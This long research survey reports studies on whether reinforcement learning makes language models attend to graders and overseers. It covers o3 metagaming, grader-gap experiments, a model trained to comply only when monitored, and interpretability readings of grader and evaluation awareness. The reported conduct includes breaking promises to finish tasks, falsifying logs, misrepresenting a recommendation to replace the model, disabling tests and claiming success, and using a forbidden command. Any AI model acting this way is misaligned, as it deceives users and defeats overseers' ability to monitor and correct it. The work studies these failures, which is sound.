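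The critic's main example comes from the study's transcripts. A question from the Situational Awareness Dataset asks whether a piece of text is part of a process developers use to oversee the model. The late o3 checkpoint tried to work out what the question meant, why somebody would ask it and which dataset it came from. The critic points out that the prompt practically invited this, since it was already about why somebody had shown the model a piece of text. A careful person might have reasoned the same way.

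The researchers accept that the concept is loose and that they should have explained this example better. They included it to show that such reasoning is often too complicated to sort into aligned and misaligned. They also point out that they never called metagaming harmful in itself. But they think the concept captures a real difference in clearer cases, such as when a model working on an engineering problem reasons that it shouldn't cheat because a monitor might be watching, even though the task doesn't mention a monitor.

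The objection is strong against any single figure for how often a model metagames, since a monitor that drew the boundary differently would get a different count. It is weaker against the rise across checkpoints, because each checkpoint faced the same tests. A vague boundary would have affected the early and late results alike, unless the late checkpoint's odd vocabulary also changed how the monitor judged it. Counting how often a model writes about "reward" or searches its files for a grader doesn't require drawing that boundary, and both counts increased.

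The boundary also matters less for whether competence leads to overseer-modelling. Bob's model works out how he will assess its code, so it holds predictive information about its overseer even if Bob wanted it to. The critic thinks capable models routinely infer the purposes behind a prompt. If so, understanding a task includes modelling its author, which makes some overseer-modelling harder to avoid.

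### Evidence from other runs

The o3 study shows that a model can start to reason much more about graders without training on alignment tasks. It can't show which feature of the training caused this, because there was no comparison run with different tasks or rewards. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because it relies on unreleased checkpoints and internal datasets. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also rose in more recent RL runs, which makes a fluke less likely, but those runs may share whatever feature of OpenAI's methods was responsible.

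Even within the o3 lineage, the rise doesn't appear in every test. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. Both reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, although the tendency to side with the grader grew over the run. Tasks that make the grader conspicuous may prompt this reasoning early in training, leaving less room for it to increase.

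Anthropic has since reported something similar. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes growing speculation about graders as the most concerning trend in that model's training, including some cases early on where nothing in the prompt indicated grading. The effect is therefore unlikely to be unique to OpenAI. But this is a weaker test of capability training alone, because Anthropic also tried to train certain values into the model.

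Models from other developers also metagame. In *SCARCE* (2026), a study of coding agents that negotiate with one another over long projects, GLM-5.3 speculated about what "the graders likely check". In the negotiations, it did so only when its remaining time was exactly zero, which made a valid bid impossible. This resembles o3, which metagamed when it couldn't tell what a good answer would be. But the study compares finished agents, so it doesn't show where they learned to metagame or whether the tendency grew during training.

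The closest work to an open replication uses the public Olmo 3 checkpoints. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that Olmo mentioned possible tests more often after its final stage of RL, and so did Heidari and colleagues. But the increase they found in the 32B model consisted entirely of weak or ambiguous remarks. The share of answers that showed explicit awareness of a test or adapted to it stayed at 0.13%.

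These results don't contradict the o3 study. They are counts of how often models mentioned tests, mostly on single prompts about honesty or harmful requests, whereas the o3 study found the widest increase in reasoning about graders of any kind. Before its RL began, Olmo had also learned to mention tests by imitating another model. A proper replication would apply RL on capability tasks to an open model that hadn't already learned to mention tests, then measure how often it metagames on long engineering tasks at each checkpoint.

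## Do models act on what they believe about graders, or only repeat habits learned in training?

Suppose the agent that repairs payment software attaches a test to every change. It may do this because it believes its grader rewards tests, or it may be repeating a habit that scored well in training. Both explanations predict the same changes, so watching the agent work can't distinguish them. A researcher has to alter what the agent believes about the grader while leaving its habits alone. If the agent then stops attaching tests, its belief must have affected what it did.

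### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of one model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs about the grader, a method they call contrastive SDF. Both copies start with the same habits, so any later difference in their behavior comes from the documents.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt instead can give misleading results. In one trial, the prompt said that a grader and users preferred different things, and the model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Its choice looked like loyalty to users but was based on a guess about what graders would reward.

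The documents include company style guides, transcripts of staff meetings and scripts for training videos, about 4,600 for each combination of party and preference. They describe what each party rewards and never show a model acting on it, since the model might simply imitate what it read. The preferences concern matters of style with no right answer:

- building a list with a comprehension or with an explicit loop;
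- putting text in single or double quotation marks;
- catching errors or letting the program stop.

Each copy also learns that some other party wants the opposite, because models otherwise tend to assume that everyone agrees. In an early trial, the researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law requiring comprehensions. The model began writing comprehensions, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law. It couldn't have made that inference if the documents had said the leadership wanted loops.

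The *grader gap* is the difference between the two copies in how often they show a feature. Here is how it would look for three imaginary models, with invented numbers:

| Imaginary model | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when users want them and the grader wants loops | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Repeats a habit | 60% | 60% | 0 |
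| Follows users | 35% | 75% | −40 points |

The second copy shows that the habitual model writes comprehensions just as often when the grader wants loops. With only the first copy, the model would seem to side with the grader most of the time. A gap of zero could mean that a model acts out of habit, but it could also mean that the model responds equally to both parties or failed to absorb the documents.

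Percentage points understate changes near 0% or 100%. If a model's two copies used comprehensions 99% and 90% of the time, the gap would be only 9 points, but the odds of a comprehension would be 99 to 1 in one copy and 9 to 1 in the other. When they average over features, the researchers therefore compare the logarithms of the odds:

log-odds gap = ln( *p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁) ) − ln( *p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂) )

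Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two copies. The 9-point gap comes to about 2.4 on this scale, slightly more than the 2.2 for the imaginary model that follows its grader.

### The gap grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the capability training of o3, the same run in which reasoning about graders increased. They used four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law, which they expected to matter least. They finetuned 36 models per checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, for three features and in both directions. They then observed the style of each model's code on 14 sets of coding tasks.

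The average gap rose between the early and late checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader. In the other three, such as users against leadership, it stayed flat or changed relatively little. The researchers take this as evidence that training made the model more responsive to the grader, rather than to whatever authority the documents described.

The flat results do not rule out the possibility that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better. If a model cared equally about users and leadership, better absorption would make it respond more strongly to both, and the gap between them would stay near zero. But if the model already leaned slightly towards the grader, better absorption would enlarge that lean. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with the possibility that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to recall the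 documents, and concluded that neither accounts for the rise.

The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less consistent on programming exercises that the model solved as an agent. Graders' preferences may influence the model less on those exercises, or it may not have recalled the invented documents. The researchers suspect that complex environments generally make such recall less reliable. Most of the tasks were short, so the results provide little direct evidence about an agent several hours into a long job.

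### Honesty that depends on the grader

Because siding with a grader over quotation marks is harmless, Højmark and colleagues made a second set of documents about honesty. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other version swaps their preferences.

In the promise task, the model needs a certain tool to finish its coding job, and a supervisor will grant the necessary access only if the model promises never to use that tool. The model must choose between failing the task and breaking its word. These are the rates at which it broke its promise:

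| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint acted on what it believed about the grader rather than only repeating a habit. It broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. The rate fell to 9% when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task completed.

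One transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, shows how a model's belief about its grader could affect what it does. The model recalled that the leadership treats lying as a failure even when the task gets done. It considered whether the scenario was a test of honesty, but decided that the real grader would run unit tests and fail an honest admission. It then broke its promise without telling the user.

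The result also held in Log Falsification, where honest reporting has bad consequences for the model's task. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. However, the honesty documents described situations like the promise task, in which some constraint blocks the work. An agent in an unfamiliar job would have to work out for itself how its beliefs about the grader applied.

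Contrastive SDF also gives the model a prediction about the grader, which may be true or false. It can therefore show that a model uses such a prediction, but not whether the model would have formed an accurate one by itself. The late checkpoint could be very willing to follow its grader and still be bad at guessing what the grader wants. It seemed to guess badly when it dismissed real threats of review as bluffs.

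### Checking the measure on models with known loyalties

Nobody knows in advance which authority o3 follows, so Højmark and colleagues also trained and tested three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. One was trained to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version sided with the party it had been trained to please. The version trained to please graders used comprehensions 81 points more often when the grader preferred them than when users did.

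The version meant to please users gave less convincing results, leaning slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new goal least well. The invented documents may also have made the grader's wishes more believable than the users'. Such a bias could distort the size of any one gap, but it is a poor explanation for why the gap grew over time, since every o3 checkpoint trained on the same documents.

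Redwood Research provided a more independent check. It had trained two models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where they could pass by tampering with the tests, and both had learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training. They measured the gap for comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three opponents:

| Model | Original | After learning to exploit its rewards |
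|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The jump in gpt-oss-120b suggests that training on one kind of exploit made the model more responsive to its grader in general. If it had learned only a narrow trick for tampering with tests, it wouldn't have become more inclined to follow the grader's preference in list-building, which is unrelated to tampering and which it learned about only from the new documents.

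Kimi's much smaller shift fits Redwood's impression that the model picked up reward-seeking more slowly and reasoned about it less openly. But the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which a model from another company has less reason to treat as its own, and that could explain the small gap. A null result would also be hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable measurements, so the absence of a gap in a new model might only mean that the method needs more work.

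### Habits that outlive their purpose

The critic who objected to the concept of metagaming accepts that these models can adapt to their graders, but argues that much of the odd behaviour people see in ordinary use comes from simpler "reward-instilled reflexes" rather than "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex stays the same whatever the model learns about its present situation, while a model flexibly pursuing reward changes its actions when new information changes what would earn reward.

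The critic's main example is the verbal mannerisms of recent chatbots, such as Claude Fable 5's habit of advertising its own honesty. These probably earned approval from AI judges in training, presumably because somebody expected users to like them. When a user explains that a mannerism is irritating, the model can agree and give an accurate account of why it fails, then do it again in the next reply. If the model were trying to please this user, or a judge who cared whether this user was pleased, it should stop. (Anthropic could reduce some of these habits by suppressing the model's internal representation of its grader, so even a reflex may depend partly on that representation.)

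The critic also imagines a model whose training environments all had the same security flaw. The model learns one command that exploits the flaw and later starts every session in deployment with it, even though the command refers to a folder that doesn't exist there. This would be annoying, but it wouldn't make the model better at breaking into other systems. To break into them, the model would have to notice that the command had failed, work out how the new system differed and try something else.

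Højmark and colleagues mention that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recorded a higher cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same agent setup. The critic also argues that if the model treated everything as a test to beat, it should be nearly useless for discussing software design, where there is no answer key. But the critic uses it almost daily for such discussions and has not seen it cheat. Some of the resulting code has real users, who would complain if the advice were only superficially good.

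The critic suggests that models pursue reward flexibly when their work looks like a graded episode, with a definite task and a measurable result, and behave differently elsewhere. Similarly, a student might exploit a teacher's habit of making the correct multiple-choice answer the longest, but later feel no urge to look for a marking scheme at work. In informal trials, the critic found that models fixated on a score when a program kept reporting one to them. When the same scoring criteria were presented as a guide to what the user wanted, the models produced work closer to what the critic actually wanted. These trials weren't systematic, and the critic presents the explanation as a hypothesis to test.

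One of the researchers who worked on both o3 studies replied that the critic relies too much on personal experience. Other heavy users regularly see models exploit flawed checks in everyday coding, and he thinks evidence from several developers increasingly supports flexible pursuit. He also doubts that design discussions are as far from training as they seem. Laboratories commonly use one model to write scoring criteria and another to apply them, so RL may have graded models on giving good design advice. He added that nobody claims models cheat all the time.

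He also said he didn't know what would convince the critic that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The critic replied that no convincing was needed, and called the contrastive SDF study very interesting. Both accept that the behaviour depends on context. Højmark and colleagues likewise describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, rather than something a model either has or lacks. The remaining dispute is over how much ordinary use falls within that range.

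Other readers raised two complications. First, work that looks graded also tends to involve long runs without human contact, while ordinary use often involves frequent corrections. One reader described an agent that was left alone to make several hundred tests pass and reported success after disabling 15 tests and writing fixed answers for ten others. The length of the run might explain this just as well as the task's resemblance to a test. Second, a reflex may respond to cues, so with more varied training, a collection of reflexes tied to many features of a situation could become hard to distinguish from flexible pursuit.

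### What each view predicts in a new job

Suppose a second company adopts the payment agent. Its reviewer keeps tests in a separate project and doesn't want them attached to changes. The competing views lead to different expectations:

| Change in the agent's situation | Fixed habit | Pursuit of the grader everywhere | Pursuit only where work looks graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer asks for changes without tests | It keeps attaching tests | It stops if it thinks her verdict is the grade | It stops because she asked |
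| The company shows it a running score for every change | It works as before | It tries to raise the score, even against her wishes | It switches to raising the score |
| The agent learns that nobody will score the work | It works as before | Its behaviour becomes hard to predict | It does what she seems to want |

The contrastive SDF results count against fixed habit as a complete explanation, because both copies of a model begin with the same habits. We can't tell from these results which of the other two views is right, since the tests were mostly coding problems with definite answers, which look like graded work even without a score in the prompt. A better test would apply contrastive SDF to the same tasks presented both as scored exercises and as ordinary conversations with a colleague. If the grader gap appeared only in the scored version, the critic would be right about where models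 pursue reward.

How much an agent needs to know about its overseers also depends on which view is right. An agent with fixed habits needs to know nothing about them, while one that tries to satisfy the grader everywhere benefits from predicting them accurately in every job. On the critic's view, the agent must at least recognise when its work is graded, and how well it predicts its overseers in other work may depend on what its users need.

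### A model that learned to comply when watched

In the o3 experiments, following the grader was a way to score well. A model could also adapt its behaviour to an overseer because the overseer threatens some other goal the model has. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) studied whether ordinary RL would remove such behaviour or strengthen it.

The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model with public weights, to have the benign goal of helping as many people as possible, as much as possible, over time. The model valued its continued operation only as a way to help more people, and it judged rules by their consequences. It also had information about how oversight works. The training included no examples of the model behaving differently when someone was watching.

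The researchers then placed the model in three jobs where company policy conflicted with helping the user. In the sales job, the policy was to recommend the expensive plan to everyone, including customers who needed only the free one. In the coding job, the model was supposed to fix errors for paying customers but not for free users. In the third job, it had to pass questions on certain sensitive subjects to a weaker model. RL rewarded compliance with the policy and, where applicable, the quality of the work.

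Every training episode was monitored. A model that always followed the policy and one that followed it only when monitored would therefore have received identical rewards. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues measured the difference afterwards by comparing compliance in matched monitored and unmonitored episodes:

oversight gap = compliance when monitored − compliance when unmonitored

(They call this the "oversight flip".) The averages over four training runs per job were:

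| Job | Gap before RL | Gap after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10% | 95% |
| Coding | 1% | 61% |
| Sensitive questions | 18% | 43% |

After RL, an automated classifier found reasoning about the consequences of oversight in 92–100% of monitored episodes, up from 2–26%, though researchers have not yet checked the classifier against human judgements. In one sales episode from before RL, the model identified the free plan as suitable for a non-profit organisation but noted that a reviewer was watching. It used a prediction about its overseer to choose an action, weighing the harm of overcharging this customer against the chance that the company would withdraw the model and leave future customers without help.

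The behaviour persisted through changes that should have disrupted a simple reflex. It carried over from each job to the other two, and it continued when the researchers presented the monitoring information in unfamiliar formats, including a plain sentence. But it didn't extend to every conflict. In an outside test, the model had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. It misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of episodes before RL and in 4.5–11% afterwards.

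This experiment shows a gap in any safety check based only on training rewards. The monitor was always present, so information about it could not raise the model's score. That information still mattered to the model's own goal, because the company might withdraw a model that broke the policy. A developer could correctly conclude that the reward gave the model no reason to predict the monitor and still end up with a model that behaved differently when the monitor was absent.

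### How robust the pattern was

A large difference between monitored and unmonitored compliance can be temporary. RL teaches a model to comply in the monitored episodes first, and the habit may take longer to spread to unmonitored ones. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues stopped training as a developer might, when monitored compliance levelled off and without looking at unmonitored behaviour. When they continued training, the gap persisted in the sales job but shrank in every run of the sensitive-questions job, reaching zero in two of the four. So further training might have removed more of the behaviour, though 20 steps of RL were too few to tell.

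The researchers repeated the sales experiment on other models, with mixed results:

- **Qwen3.8-27B** reproduced the effect. Three of four runs ended with a gap of at least 96%, and the fourth reached 87% after further training. But in one of the two runs whose reasoning the researchers classified, the model complied mainly because the policy told it to.
- **Qwen3.5-397B** had a gap of 31% before RL and 25% afterwards, so RL preserved the behaviour without strengthening it.
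- **The Nemotron models** did not reproduce it. Two of them rarely checked whether they were being monitored, another often complied even when unmonitored, and the largest mostly followed the policy for its own sake and developed only a small gap.

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues had tuned their methods to get a strong effect in Kimi, which may explain some of these failures. They also chose the wording of users' requests in each job, favouring versions where the model already reasoned about oversight for the sake of future users. The experiment therefore shows that RL can strengthen behaviour that depends on oversight, but not how often ordinary training would do so.

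### Knowing about the monitor without acting on it

The comparison with a control model is the most direct evidence on whether information about overseers changes how a model behaves. The researchers trained another copy of Kimi K2.6 on the material about tools and oversight, but not on the goal or the attitude to rules, and then put it through the same RL.

In the coding and sensitive-questions jobs, the control showed no sign of complying only when monitored. The coding result is less informative because the control rarely checked whether it was being monitored. It had general information about oversight but usually didn't detect the monitor in a particular episode. The sensitive-questions job is a better example of a model having beliefs about oversight without acting on them. Even before RL, the control followed the policy in 95.8% of monitored episodes and the same share of unmonitored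 ones.

The results for the sales job were less clear. Before RL, the control's compliance was 35 percentage points higher when monitored, compared with 10 points for the model with the implanted goal. After RL, the control's gap ranged from 6 to 39 points across the four runs, far below the other model's 95 points. The control's reasoning before RL was mostly about following company policy, and in some runs it was still learning to apply the policy without a monitor. A difference in behaviour alone therefore can't show that a model is complying strategically, so the researchers also had to consider its reasoning.

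So a model can have information about oversight without acting on it. Giving Kimi a goal that the monitor could obstruct, and teaching it to treat rules as means to an end, was enough to change this. The control doesn't show which of those traits mattered. It also received far less training than the model it was compared with, so the amount of training could explain some of the difference. A control trained on an equal amount of neutral material would help rule that out.

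## Can task skill and attention to graders be separated inside one model?

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained a second copy of Kimi to learn how a new goal changes a model's use of information about oversight. Researchers can run a more direct test on a finished model by weakening its internal representation of the grader while it works and checking whether the work gets worse. If it does, the model's skill depends on attention to the grader, at least at that moment.

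Anthropic tried to separate task skill from attention to graders on coding tasks for the system card of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026. The model presented its work differently, but its solutions stayed much the same. Anthropic tested a different version of Mythos 5 from the one it released, and warns that the released model could give significantly different results.

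### Finding a grader in the activations

The analysis covers coding environments from the model's RL training, which Anthropic divided into high and low risk of "grader hacking", where a model earns extra reward by exploiting a grader that is itself a model. A model that judges how the agent behaved may give credit for the right phrases in the agent's covering message, which has no effect on whether a unit test passes.

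For each transcript, Anthropic:

1. picked 50 random tokens from the text the model had written;
2. used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the activations at those tokens;
3. checked the descriptions for signs of grader awareness;
4. gave any that showed such signs to a Claude model, along with the nearby text and a summary of the transcript and its environment.

The Claude model then judged whether the transcript really contained unwritten grader awareness. If so, it labelled the awareness nominal (only registering a grader) or exploitative (considering how the grader will see the work).

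The second judgement matters because NLA output includes false statements. If an NLA wrongly mentioned a grader at just 1% of tokens, a sample of 50 tokens from each transcript would contain at least one false mention in about 39% of transcripts (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>). A sample this small could also easily miss brief awareness. If a model represented its grader at only 1% of its tokens, perhaps around one important decision, the sample would miss all of those tokens about 61% of the time.

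The judge could introduce a bias of its own, since it had a summary of the environment and might have read ambiguous descriptions in that light. Anthropic therefore cross-checked the results with probes, which need no judge. It recorded the activations at the end of the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of five longer versions. These added, for example, that this was a training episode, that somebody would grade the code's style, or that the assistant was exploiting an LLM judge. The difference between the short prompt and a longer one gives a direction *v*. The score for an activation *a* is its cosine similarity to that direction, after subtracting the average activation *ā*:

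score = (*a* − *ā*) · *v* / ( |*a* − *ā*| |*v*| )

Scores were broadly higher in the high-risk environments and, within those environments, higher on the transcripts that the NLA procedure had marked as grader-aware. Two different methods therefore gave consistent results about where the awareness was concentrated. Anthropic also tried to measure it with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, but failed. It suspects that its autoencoders lacked the relevant features or that its way of interpreting them was inadequate, possibly because grader awareness combines several simpler concepts.

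### Which coding tasks went with it

Nominal and exploitative awareness were both considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness almost never occurred elsewhere. Most of the awareness in the high-risk environments was still nominal. This roughly fits the earlier analysis of incentives, because knowing about a grader helps more when the reward depends on the grader's taste. But the two groups of environments also differ in their prompts and objectives, so the comparison can't show that exploitable graders caused the difference.

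The model was also learning to write code in the low-risk environments, apparently with much less attention to graders. This is only weak evidence that coding skill can develop without that attention, because the same model trained in both groups of environments and could have carried what it learned from one to the other.

Anthropic found that both nominal and exploitative grader awareness rose over training in the high-risk environments, with nominal awareness rising more. A separate count based on the chain of thought also rose. The monitor that produced this count looked for references to guidelines or instructions that did not exist in the task. It flagged far fewer episodes than the NLAs did, so studies that rely on written reasoning, such as the work on o3's checkpoints, may miss most grader awareness.

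### Weakening the representation while the model works

To test whether this grader awareness affects the model's behavior, Anthropic steered the model's activations away from it at every layer. The researchers built three steering directions by comparing a plain prompt about writing code with prompts that mentioned grading in training, exploitation of an LLM judge, or a style that exploits the judge.

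The push was small so that the model would remain coherent. In Anthropic's experiments on evaluation awareness, which used the same method, the strength was 0.01 on a scale where 1 matches the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer. As a control, the researchers also steered with the difference between a sentence about a train arriving at the station and one about it leaving.

They tracked three habits in what the model told users about its work:

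- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls;
- advertising its own good conduct, which Anthropic calls "virtue signaling";
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions.

All three became less common on a random sample of the high-risk environments. The model's behavioural reward, the part that depends on its conduct, also fell. The most specifically targeted direction reduced this reward most. Anthropic also observed that steering mainly changed presentation and had little effect on the solutions' content or strategy, but it didn't quantify this.

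If the agent that repairs payment software were given the same treatment, it would fix the bug in the same way but leave out the sentence assuring the reviewer that it had respected her instructions. Its skill at repairing software would have been separated, at least partly, from its attention to the grader. This is evidence against the idea that a skilled agent must attend to its grader at every moment to work well.

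It is harder to say how fully skill and attention to graders were separated. Anthropic had the impression that the solutions were similar, but we have no comparison of how many tests they passed. A small loss of skill could easily go unnoticed without one, especially on long tasks, where a slightly higher chance of error at each step adds up. If steering lowered the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99.8%, the chance of completing 500 steps without an error would fall from about 61% to 37%, although any single step would look as good as before.

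The result is also less surprising than it sounds because the researchers deliberately kept the push too weak to noticeably damage the quality of the output. That was a sensible way to rule out changes caused by incoherence, but it also made them unlikely to see a large loss of skill. A stronger push might remove more of the grader representation and do more harm to the code, but it would then be difficult to tell whether the code got worse because the model needed the representation or because the push had disrupted the model more generally.

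An agent may also need to model its grader to learn a skill, but not to use it later. Suppose the payment agent learned, early in training, to guess which hidden tests its grader would run. This could have taught it that refunds, currency conversion and duplicate charges often go wrong. The finished agent could check all three out of habit, without relying on any representation of a grader. Weakening that representation would then leave its code unchanged, even though the agent might never have learned to write such code without it.

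Anthropic's experiment began after the model had acquired its skills, so it can't rule out that the model needed grader awareness to learn them. It supports the view that skill and grader awareness can be partly separated at run time in one version of one model. To show that the model could have learned the same skills without grader awareness, researchers would have to weaken its representation of graders throughout training, confirm that the representation had not returned in another form, and compare the finished model with a normally trained one on the same tasks.

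### Real work and realistic prompts

Anthropic also found that grader awareness was low overall in transcripts from the model's use inside the company. So without any steering, the model did real coding work while paying much less attention to a grader than it did in the high-risk environments.

However, the measurement covers only awareness of graders, and a grader is only one kind of overseer. When a colleague asks for a change and then reviews it, an agent may predict what she will accept without representing anyone as a grader. An agent with low grader awareness at work may therefore still model the people there in detail. Internal deployment differs from training in many other ways, including the tasks and how people phrase them.

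For a closer comparison, Anthropic made prompts from training environments look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and swapping in parts of a deployment harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The habits of presentation became less common and the model's training reward fell, as they had under steering. But grader awareness, as measured by the NLA, fell only modestly.

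So something besides grader awareness must help produce the habits. The model may have learned to flag judgement calls in response to wording typical of training prompts, whether or not it represents a grader, which would be close to the reward-instilled reflexes discussed earlier. The steering results suggest that awareness contributes as well. A company that made its training prompts more realistic might reduce the flagging but leave most of the awareness in place.

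This affects whether training carries over to real use. If a behaviour depends on a representation that is active in training but mostly inactive in real use, the developer will see less of the behaviour in real use than in training. For the three habits, this would matter little, since Anthropic doubts they are desirable. It would be more serious if the payment agent had learned to ask before deleting customer data but did so mainly when it expected to be graded.

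Anthropic found no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies when it suppressed grader awareness. It didn't directly test the opposite worry, that grader awareness in training teaches a model to exploit success criteria in general. It suggests testing this by steering a model *towards* grader awareness and checking whether it exploits its tasks more. That experiment could also show whether extra attention to the grader ever improves a solution.

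### Instruments that disagree

All of these results depend on measuring what a model represents, and the available methods don't agree well. The clearest evidence of this disagreement comes from the same system card's work on evaluation awareness. Anthropic used probes, NLAs and follow-up questions to the model to compare staged audits of Mythos 5 with real internal sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent.

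For audits that reused material from real Claude Code sessions, the probe scores were similar to those from actual sessions, but the NLA readings and the model's own ratings were much higher. A researcher with only the probes might have concluded that these audits passed for real work, which the NLA readings would have contradicted. In many individual scenarios, only the NLAs clearly separated audits from real use, while the probes did better in few.

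Each instrument could distinguish audits from real sessions overall and gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios. For instance, a request to explain research on money and happiness counted as innocuous, while one to buy weapons-grade nuclear material counted as highly suspicious.

A model can recognise far more than it mentions. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In one evaluation, Opus 5 mentioned without prompting that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs. When the institute gave it real deployment data paired with synthetic reproductions and asked it to tell them apart, it was right 95% of the time.

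Steering has a related problem, because a direction built from a few prompts may capture more than the intended concept. Anthropic cites Aranguri and Bloom's finding that a direction meant to separate tests from conversations may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and its own experiments supported this.

The directions for grader awareness could have a similar flaw. One came from a prompt about a style that exploits the judge, so steering against it might change the model's style directly rather than through its beliefs about a grader. The control sentences about trains can't rule this out, because they test only whether steering of any kind has the same effect. A better control would contrast writing code plainly with writing it in an elaborate style, without mentioning a grader.

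Anthropic compared several internal directions meant to represent a model's awareness of being evaluated. Suppressing them led to modest increases in several categories of misaligned behaviour. If the directions represent roughly what Anthropic intended, some of the model's good conduct depends on suspecting a test. Good conduct could therefore be harder than coding skill to separate from awareness of oversight.

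### Earlier and later Claude models

Before Mythos 5, Anthropic examined training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview for unstated awareness of graders, and in the Claude Opus 4.8 card it singled out growing speculation about graders as a worrying trend. The later cards measure different things, so their figures don't form a single series.

Anthropic gave an investigator model access to an NLA and had it study Opus 5 transcripts that other monitors had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot. One of the most prominent themes was that Opus 5 represented its task as having a grader or hidden test to satisfy. Because the transcripts had already been flagged, this does not show how common such representations are in ordinary work.

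One of these transcripts shows how attention to a grader can replace good work. While auditing expenses, Opus 5 noticed that one receipt fell under several overlapping rules, so adding the charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, it proposed including both charges and noting the overlap. At the same point, the NLA produced "maybe the grader is lenient". The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. The model evidently had the skill to spot the problem, but a guess about the grader may have made it less careful.

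In another case, Opus 5 calculated that a company's net working capital was $3,300, which wasn't among the multiple-choice options. It then guessed at the answer key and chose $3,600, leaving out a detailed breakdown that would have exposed the mismatch. The two abilities can be seen separately in its reasoning because the calculation and the guess about the key gave different answers.

A model can notice how to please a grader and still decide not to. Anthropic checked 350 transcripts from cybersecurity and AI research evaluations of Opus 5 for signs of deliberate underperformance. In sixteen of them, the model had found a way to score more points but decided against it, on the grounds that it would be a hack, gaming the evaluation, or contrary to the spirit of the task.

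Awareness of graders can also appear outside training. During internal use, a near-final version of Opus 5 used a command that its instructions prohibited to fetch a web page. NLA readings suggested that it was speculating about how a grader might perceive its actions, although there was no training grader. This is a single transcript that Anthropic examined because of the rule violation, so it doesn't contradict the low overall awareness in Mythos 5's deployment.

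The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives figures for grader awareness that the model states openly. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read RL transcripts and mark those in which the model reasoned about a grader or reward, excluding cases where the prompt mentioned one. At the start of RL, Mythos 5.1 did this in most of its long agentic coding episodes. By the end of training, the rate was about 5% in environments concerned with alignment and with being helpful, honest and harmless.

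Episode length significantly affected the rate of grader mentions, which is relevant to long-horizon work, but some of that effect may arise because longer episodes give a model more chances to mention a grader. If a model mentions a grader in 30% of short episodes, and each half of a double-length episode independently has the same 30% chance of a mention, the rate in the longer episodes will be 51%, even if the model is no more attentive to its grader at any given moment.

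Stated awareness of graders stayed fairly constant through RL in Mythos 5.1, unlike in Mythos 5, so much of it must have come from earlier training or from the first part of the run. Anthropic's training data includes text generated by other models, so Mythos 5.1 might have learned to mention graders by imitation, as Olmo 3 seems to have done. A rapid early rise is also possible, because the first data point averages over the first sixth of the run and could hide it. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mentioned graders at similar rates on matched tasks from 16 coding environments, which were chosen partly because awareness was high there.

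Frequent attention to graders coincided with very little successful cheating in Mythos 5.1. On a large family of agentic coding environments, it earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. It tried to get answers or hidden tests much more often, in roughly 20% of episodes in the environments it shared with recent models. Anthropic doesn't think most of the grader-aware episodes involved exploitation.

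For the newest models, the available figures concern evaluation awareness rather than grader awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the shares that reached this level:

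| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

In an essay, cheema objects that these figures don't show how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A model that expects a test might check its work more carefully, hide a shortcut or refuse a request, and all three could earn the same score.

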